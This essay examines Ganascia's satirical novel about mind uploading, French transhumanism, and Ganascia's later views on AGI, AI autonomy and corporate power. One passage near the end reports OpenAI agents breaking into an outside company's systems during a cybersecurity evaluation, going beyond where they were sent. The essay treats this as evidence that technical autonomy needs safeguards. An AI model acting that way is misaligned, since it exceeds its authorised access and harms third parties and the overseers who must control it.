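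Even the characters' names are religious. Michèle, Raphaël and the pseudonymous Gabriel share their names with the three archangels whom the Catholic Church venerates by name. In Hebrew, all three names end in *El*, meaning God, and Michèle's new email address ends in "ether.el". The 40-day wait in the mail server's notice also has religious models, since forty days separate Easter from the Ascension and Orthodox Christians hold a memorial service on the fortieth day after a death. Ganascia's afterlife thus has a waiting period, announced in an error message written in bad English. Ganascia had to invent little here, because mail servers really do send failure notices from an address called "mailer-daemon", after the Greek word for a spirit between gods and humans, and Ethernet is named after the ether that physicists once thought filled space.

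The sect is named after Way of the Future, a real organisation that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, founded in 2015 to promote the worship of a deity based on AI. It became widely known in 2017, when he told *Wired* that it would have a gospel and a place of worship. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it. Levandowski had also pleaded guilty to one count of stealing a trade secret, for which Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Dufayet (2025), in *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou*, says he was convicted of stealing 14,000 confidential files, but that figure comes from the accusations of Waymo, Google's self-driving company.

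The resemblance is mostly in the name. Levandowski wanted people to prepare for a machine cleverer than themselves, but he didn't offer a way to escape death. Terasem, a movement that the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt co-founded in 2004, is a closer match. Its members hold that death is optional and that God is technological. They store diaries, photographs and recordings as "mindfiles", from which future software is supposed to recreate them. Terasem has also commissioned a talking robot head modelled on Rothblatt's wife, Bina. Dufayet also quotes Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

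### Robots, jargon and footnotes

Michèle has chosen a new body made by Ishiguro Corp., which Raphaël has to order for her. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, of Osaka University, presented his first geminoid in 2006. It was a silicone copy of himself that he could operate remotely, so that it spoke with his voice and moved its lips when he did. He formed the word from the Latin for "twin" because each geminoid duplicates a particular living person. Michèle's robot has a hidden operator, as Ishiguro's does, but it isn't a copy of anyone. Raphaël wanted it to have Michèle's own face, as a true geminoid of her would.

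Varvogliss also uses an older word for the robot, *andréide*. Auguste de Villiers de l'Isle-Adam popularised it in *L'Ève future* (1886), a novel in which Thomas Edison, who was still alive at the time, builds an artificial woman for an English lord. The lord loves his mistress's body but can't bear her mind, so Edison copies the body and supplies a better mind. Ganascia reverses this, and Raphaël's mother keeps her mind but gets a new body. Like Villiers, he also makes a famous living inventor part of the fiction. The doctor's promise that she will be the same person, "or almost", recalls the theory that opens Tisserand's review. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in the 1970s that small flaws in an android become more disturbing when the likeness is nearly perfect.

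Nobody at the clinic uses the word "death". Within a few pages the staff speak of excorporation, transfer, migration, transmigration and reincorporation, and Raphaël admits that he did not understand his mother's own term, digital metensomatosis. The staff also like *transfèrement*, which French officials use for moving prisoners. The word suits his mother, who is locked in a capsule two centimetres wide, and Raphaël also uses it when he tells Juliette about the permit he needs to take the corpse to Paris. Some of the doctor's phrases, such as "tangential elongation of the connectors", seem to mean nothing. Real cryonics companies, which freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, use similar language. They call their customers patients and sometimes say that a customer has "deanimated". The novel's title also makes the mother sound like an app, because *téléchargement* is the everyday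 word for downloading a film.

Ganascia also seems to tease scholars, himself included, through the mock editor's notes. When Michèle's email arrives, the editor explains in a footnote that a *courriel* was a message made only of text, with no smell, sound, image or sensation of movement. The editor adds that French purists coined the term to avoid the English "mail", and derives it from a Latin verb *correre*, "to run", which supposedly shows that such letters were very light. In fact, the Latin verb is *currere*, and the word *courriel* came from Quebec. Readers who know what an email is can see that the editor is confidently wrong about the recent past, and may trust the doctor's account of the future a little less.

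Juliette's jealousy about oysters is a quieter joke. She knows Raphaël has eaten some because she looks through his "life traces", the recordings his glasses make. She regards this checking as affection. He had switched off the cameras and microphones at the clinic to keep her from finding out. Glasses with cameras were already on sale when the novel appeared, so this part of its 2048 is far less exaggerated than the capsule.

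### Is the caricature fair?

Dufayet calls the novel a farce or fable and a caricature of transhumanist ideas. Ariel Kyrou, the essayist she is interviewing, replies that Vinge's 1993 lecture on the Singularity is itself an unintentional caricature. Some commercial projects also come close to parody. In March 2018, a year before the novel came out, Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* on Nectome, a start-up that hoped to pump embalming chemicals into the brains of terminally ill people while they were still alive, so that someone could upload their minds later. Its founder called the procedure "100 percent fatal". Twenty-five people had paid a refundable $10,000 to join the waiting list. In the novel, by contrast, Varvogliss tells Raphaël that they are surely not going to embalm his mother.

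French transhumanists complain that their critics caricature the wrong people. Marc Roux, of the Association française transhumaniste, made this case two years before the novel in a talk entitled *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (Roux, 2017). He argued that French commentators discovered the movement in the early 2000s and described it as it had been in California twenty years earlier, when it was libertarian and little concerned with health, the environment or inequality. By then many members had moved to the left. In internal surveys of the world association, which had about 2,000 members, more than 40 per cent called themselves technoprogressives and about 20 per cent libertarians. He also blamed mistranslation, since American transhumanists call a greatly improved human "posthuman", while many French critics take the word to mean something that comes after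 humanity and is bound to be inhuman.

Roux is nearly as sceptical as Ganascia about the novel's main subjects. His association doesn't support cryonics. He compares the Singularity to a spiritual doctrine about the end of time, and says that its believers repeat Moore's law like a mantra. He thinks a conscious mind on a non-biological support may be possible in the distant future, but suspects that it would be a different person from the one whose brain supplied the pattern. He also argues that if thought needs a material support, nobody can be certain of lasting for ever, because that support is finite. Michèle's battery illustrates his point, since it would still run out after ten million years.

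Roux hopes first for a longer life in good health. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Écologisme et transhumanisme*, a pamphlet by opponents of the movement, quotes the association's vice-president, Didier Cœurnelle, an elected Green politician in Belgium. He too wanted a much longer and healthier life, and one that would be peaceful and respect the environment. The organisers of an ecological fair invited him to speak in 2016, then withdrew the invitation after protests. Roux adds that many transhumanists may hope most of all to improve human behaviour by curbing aggression and widening empathy, an ambition that would need a very different plot to satirise.

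Critics have not always made these distinctions. *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in the French research organisation's magazine, CNRS Le journal, attacks the slogan "the death of death", which Roux also rejects. It then declares all the transhumanists' predictions false, which goes too far. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997.

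Roux has an interest in making his movement look moderate, and his survey figures concern politics, so they don't show how many members expected to be uploaded. He also concedes that the libertarian wing includes the heads of the technology giants, and that they are the ones making "real transhumanism". Kurzweil, who joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012, is therefore an influential target for satire, even if he isn't a typical one. Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022) gives Ganascia further support by locating the movement's core argument in its view that the mind can be reduced to information. On that view, uploading is a natural extension of the doctrine, and Roux accepts part of the premise when he allows for a conscious mind without a biological brain.

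The association's website has since published two reviews by Frédéric Balmont of Maftei's volumes on this kind of fiction, and *La notion de fiction posthumaniste* lists both. The first, from May 2021, covers the journal issue that contains her interview with Ganascia. The second, from September 2023, is titled "Where do all these crazy ideas come from?"

Ganascia does present the moderate position, but without naming it. Raphaël distinguishes prolonging life from conquering death, much as Roux does, but in the novel it is Kurzweil's admirers who send out leaflets under the name H+.

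## From 2021 to 2026: the novel reread and the critique tested

Ganascia discussed the novel with Maftei in 2021, used its character Michèle Vidal as an example in a 2022 essay, and was still telling her story in a 2024 interview.

The 2021 conversation, "Une conscience désincarnée", runs to about fourteen pages in an issue of the *Revue des sciences humaines* that Maftei edited. *La notion de fiction posthumaniste* also lists her interviews with four other novelists in the same issue, including one with Antoine Bello about *Ada*, whose title character is an AI. Tisserand found the novelists more pessimistic than the artists in the issue, and remarked that their fiction raises questions without really answering them. In her introduction, Maftei gives such fiction a more definite purpose, to influence how society sees transhumanism by working out its ideas in stories.

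Ganascia's own account is closer to Maftei's. He told Visionary Marketing that the novel describes one of the predicted endings of the Singularity. He rejects that theory but was showing it in operation.

### Michèle in *Servitudes virtuelles*

In *Servitudes virtuelles*, Ganascia (2022) turned from the future of machines to the people who use them now. He argues that we no longer live in chains but aren't really free either. Texts, images and sounds record our private and working lives, and AI techniques manipulate this data without our knowledge. He thinks people now face less coercion and more deception, which he compares to counterfeit money.

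The comparison is good because forged notes also hurt people who never touch one, since sellers distrust even genuine notes once forgeries are common. Raphaël has the same doubt when he gets an email from his mother's address and can't be sure who wrote it. The essay came out eight months before ChatGPT, and the problem has grown since. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

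The evidence that data flows steer people's opinions is more mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time there, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Conversation may influence people more than the ranking of posts does. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This finding supports Ganascia's talk of deception better than any evidence available when he wrote.

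Ganascia also attacks the usual ethics of technology. A former chair of a regulatory committee, he complains that such committees mostly issue recommendations that change nothing. Sometimes, he says, they respond to outdated fears and avoid addressing obvious risks, such as the close tracking of individuals and brain technologies designed to capture our desires. He offers readers a hammer to tap ethical principles and hear whether they are hollow, an image that recalls Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols* (1889). The publisher promises that the paperback, *Servitudes virtuelles* (Ganascia, 2025), also proposes a way to ground ethics and transform politics in a digital society.

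When Raphaël asks whether his mother could return to her own body, Dr Varvogliss tells him to respect her wishes, which she has expressed several times. By the usual standard of consent, the doctor is right. But Michèle's wishes also place duties on her son. She opens her letter by asking him, once again, to assure her of his fidelity, and tells him that he knows his duties and that she has only him left to carry them out. The novel thus contains the useful principle that a patient's consent to an operation doesn't settle what her son owes her afterwards. Picavet notes that consent becomes a literary motif in the novels Maftei studies, and adds that people very often lose their room for manoeuvre through their needs and dependences.

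Maftei argues that the essay gives the novel a teaching function. She says Ganascia the researcher uses Michèle to explain what might follow from constantly changing scientific data and to introduce notions such as digital metensomatosis. Michèle is a good example of digital dependence in one respect, because she wants to be free of her failing organs but ends up needing a clinic, a robot manufacturer and a son willing to sign the order form. But she chose this and planned it carefully, whereas Ganascia is worried about people who don't notice what is happening to them. Raphaël and Juliette fit his argument better, since Juliette goes through Raphaël's "life traces" out of curiosity and neither has had to be uploaded.

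### What a story can prove

Dufayet (2025), in *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou (janvier 2025)*, emphasizes farce and caricature, whereas Maftei emphasizes teaching. The two descriptions are compatible, since fables teach by exaggerating. Ganascia's story needs the operation to succeed, so its plot can't count as evidence that uploading is impossible, and it may even make uploading easier to imagine.

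Ridiculing the clinic's jargon doesn't show that uploading fails, because the clinic could still own a machine that works. Another writer can also imagine a happier result. In "San Junipero" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, two women upload themselves and live contentedly in a simulated seaside town. Neither the episode nor Ganascia's novel is evidence of whether uploading works.

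But a novelist can imagine uploading has worked and explore whether the people who wanted it would get what they wanted, which is a separate question from whether it is feasible. In her letter, as Naëj wrote it, Michèle looks forward to becoming a ubiquitous flux. She expects to reconquer the world, burst into it at any moment and get ahead of other people. In the same letter she asks for a body and a place in her son's flat. She wants to survive, but she also wants more power over others than her illness has left her. Readers can see this even if they accept every technical step of the operation.

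Her plan also gives Raphaël power over her. He has to register the robot in his own name, so on paper he will own his mother. She will be officially dead, and it is hard to see which court would hear her if he stopped obeying her. Varvogliss remarks that good bodies are expensive and that Michèle can afford one, which suggests that other patients can't. These problems come from property law and prices, and they would arise with any method of uploading that worked. A parliament could remove some of them by giving uploads legal rights. The story is therefore a reason to settle those rights in advance, but it doesn't prove that uploading must end in servitude.

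One invented family can't show how often such things would happen. Michèle was domineering before the operation, and another mother might have asked for her son's opinion. Still, a single coherent case is enough to counter a sweeping claim, and Raphaël's counters the claim that uploading would be a purely private decision about one's own body.

In his conversation with Dufayet, Kyrou sees a further advantage in fiction, which is that a novel can keep several explanations open. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), survivors trying to work out why humanity disappeared consider an asteroid, aliens, the Singularity and the ruin of the planet. Kyrou complains that Vinge's 1993 lecture leaves only extinction or fusion with machines, and that Vinge was therefore almost more rational as a novelist than as a scientist. This is a little unfair, because the lecture also considers the possibility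 that the Singularity never happens, but Kyrou is right about novels. Ganascia's novel gives up most of that advantage by following one prediction and making fun of it.

Publicity is a proper target for satire. In *Mutants, mondes possibles et promesses de l'aube posthumaniste*, Dufayet (2025) observes that Silicon Valley's companies make myths as well as tools, and that storytelling is still the best way to attract customers and investors. A rival story is a fair response to a sales pitch, but it does not answer the reasoning of Good or Chalmers.

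### AGI without uploading

By October 2024 Ganascia was answering questions about AGI more than about immortality. He told Visionary Marketing that AGI has nothing to do with transferring human consciousness. AI advanced enormously over the next two years while no one uploaded even a mouse's mind, which supports his distinction. But it also means that however absurd Michèle's operation in the novel is, it gives no reason to doubt AGI, so Ganascia needs other arguments for doubting it.

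One of them relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and bodily. Ganascia adds that brains differ between people, and infers that intelligence cannot be general. But height also differs between people, and it is still a single quantity. Gardner's theory also has weak experimental support, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even if Gardner were right, a machine that matched people in every one of his intelligences would be an AGI.

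Ganascia also repeated the familiar claim that Vinge had predicted the Singularity for 2023, and joked that we may all be on machines already without knowing it. The date comes from Vinge's remark in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body of his 1993 lecture, Vinge, who died in March 2024, gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the event itself, so as of 2026 the forecast has four years left.

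### Puzzles and proofs

Ganascia told the same interviewer that he enjoyed tricking chatbots with logic puzzles. When he slightly changed a familiar situation, they gave completely wrong answers. He explained that they are only modules that select words based on probabilities.

He was describing a real weakness. Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) asked language models questions like this: Alice has three brothers and two sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice counts too. Most leading models usually got it wrong, and their success rates varied widely when the numbers were changed.

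Two years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of algebraic computation, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules, regardless of how convincing the text sounds.

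These results show that Ganascia's explanation proved less than he thought. A system that picks its words by probability can still produce a valid proof if the probabilities are good enough. He could have drawn this conclusion from his own remarks earlier in the interview, when he said that people used to think language was mainly a matter of grammar, and that machines had now reproduced it with a few probabilities. He found this exciting, but did not consider that machines might reproduce logic in the same way.

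His broader position still stands because it allows for such results. He grants that machines sometimes outdo us in intelligence in the sense of ingenuity, but says they lack intelligence as a whole because they have no consciousness. By that definition, no proof could make a machine more intelligent than a person. Ganascia may define the word as he likes, but people who predict AGI are forecasting what machines will do, and a definition that includes consciousness doesn't contradict their forecast.

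### Action without a will

Ganascia said in the same interview that machines will not become autonomous. To illustrate, he imagined a self-driving car with feelings. When its passenger asks to go to the beach, the car refuses because there is too much sand and suggests the cinema, which has very clean car parks. He called such a machine a disaster and was glad it doesn't exist.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ganascia had said there was no need to worry that a machine might take people somewhere they hadn't imagined, without any given objective to explain it. The agents did go where nobody had sent them. He can reasonably reply that they were still pursuing a task people had set, and that this is technical autonomy without a will. Similarly, a car could accept the beach as its destination and drive through somebody's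 garden to get there. The car would have no preference of its own, but the garden's owner would still have a complaint. Technical autonomy is therefore dangerous enough to need its own safeguards, even without a will.

The incident also weakens his use of Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the 1640s. Ganascia quotes Pascal's remark that the machine's effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it does nothing that would let us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. Pascal was arguing from behaviour. People are often tempted to say that an agent that works around obstacles wants something, but nobody was tempted to say this of a machine that added and subtracted when somebody turned its wheels. Ganascia can answer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional systems", things whose behaviour we explain by pretending that they have beliefs and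 wishes. But then behaviour no longer settles whether a machine has a will, and he has to say what a will is beyond behaviour.

Ganascia also said it was essential that machines always remain subject to our will and control. Engineers must find ways to meet this demand, but he sometimes treats it as already true of machines.

Nothing the agents did shows that they felt anything. Ganascia is right not to infer feeling from their behaviour, but he exaggerates what his opponents have claimed. He said that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had co-written an 88-page article explaining that machines now show signs of consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Bengio and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. They concluded that no existing system was conscious, though they saw no obvious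 technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their working assumption was that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Michèle's capsule could be conscious only if the same assumption is true, so anyone who rejects it for AI should expect the capsule not to be conscious either.

A will and disobedience can also come apart. Raphaël is conscious, disapproves of what he is told to do, and does it.

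### Fear of the owners

Ganascia's main warning in 2024 was about people. He said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the danger because he hides his intentions and invites the public to leave everything to the experts. Dufayet, who interviewed Ganascia for *Entretien avec Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (janvier 2025)*, reports the same emphasis in her foreword (Dufayet, 2025). She writes that he regards AI as above all a question of power, because it is the century's next lucrative market and is already changing institutions.

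He supported the warning with the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He said that Altman had not signed it but that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had. In fact neither man signed it, though both signed a different statement that May, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement would have supported Ganascia's argument better, because the head of a leading AI company had endorsed a warning about his own company's technology.

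He was equally worried about Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. If we follow Musk, he said, Musk will decide what is in our heads, and it will be the worst dictatorship ever imagined. Existing implants are far from giving anyone that power. Dufayet describes one that researchers in California presented in 2025, which turned the brain signals of a woman paralysed eighteen years earlier into audible speech. Such a device reads signals and doesn't insert opinions. But Ganascia's question about who controls it is still a good one, because a patient who speaks through a company's software depends on that company to be able to speak.

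People can fear both the machines and their owners. If a company can't control its agents, the public has reason to watch both the company and the agents. Perfect control would make the company's owners more powerful, which is what Ganascia fears most. His insistence on human control therefore needs a rule about which humans are in charge.

Other sceptics have not changed their views since the summer of 2026. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, who now works in Paris, told *Libération* after the hacking by OpenAI's agents that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one, and that talk of it does harm when it dominates public debate (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon, much as Ganascia does, but he is more critical of naive young employees in Silicon Valley than of their bosses. Calling a prediction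 science fiction does little to show whether it is true. Ganascia in particular can't dismiss a prediction that way, because in *Servitudes virtuelles* he used a character from his own science fiction to explain the dangers of digital life.
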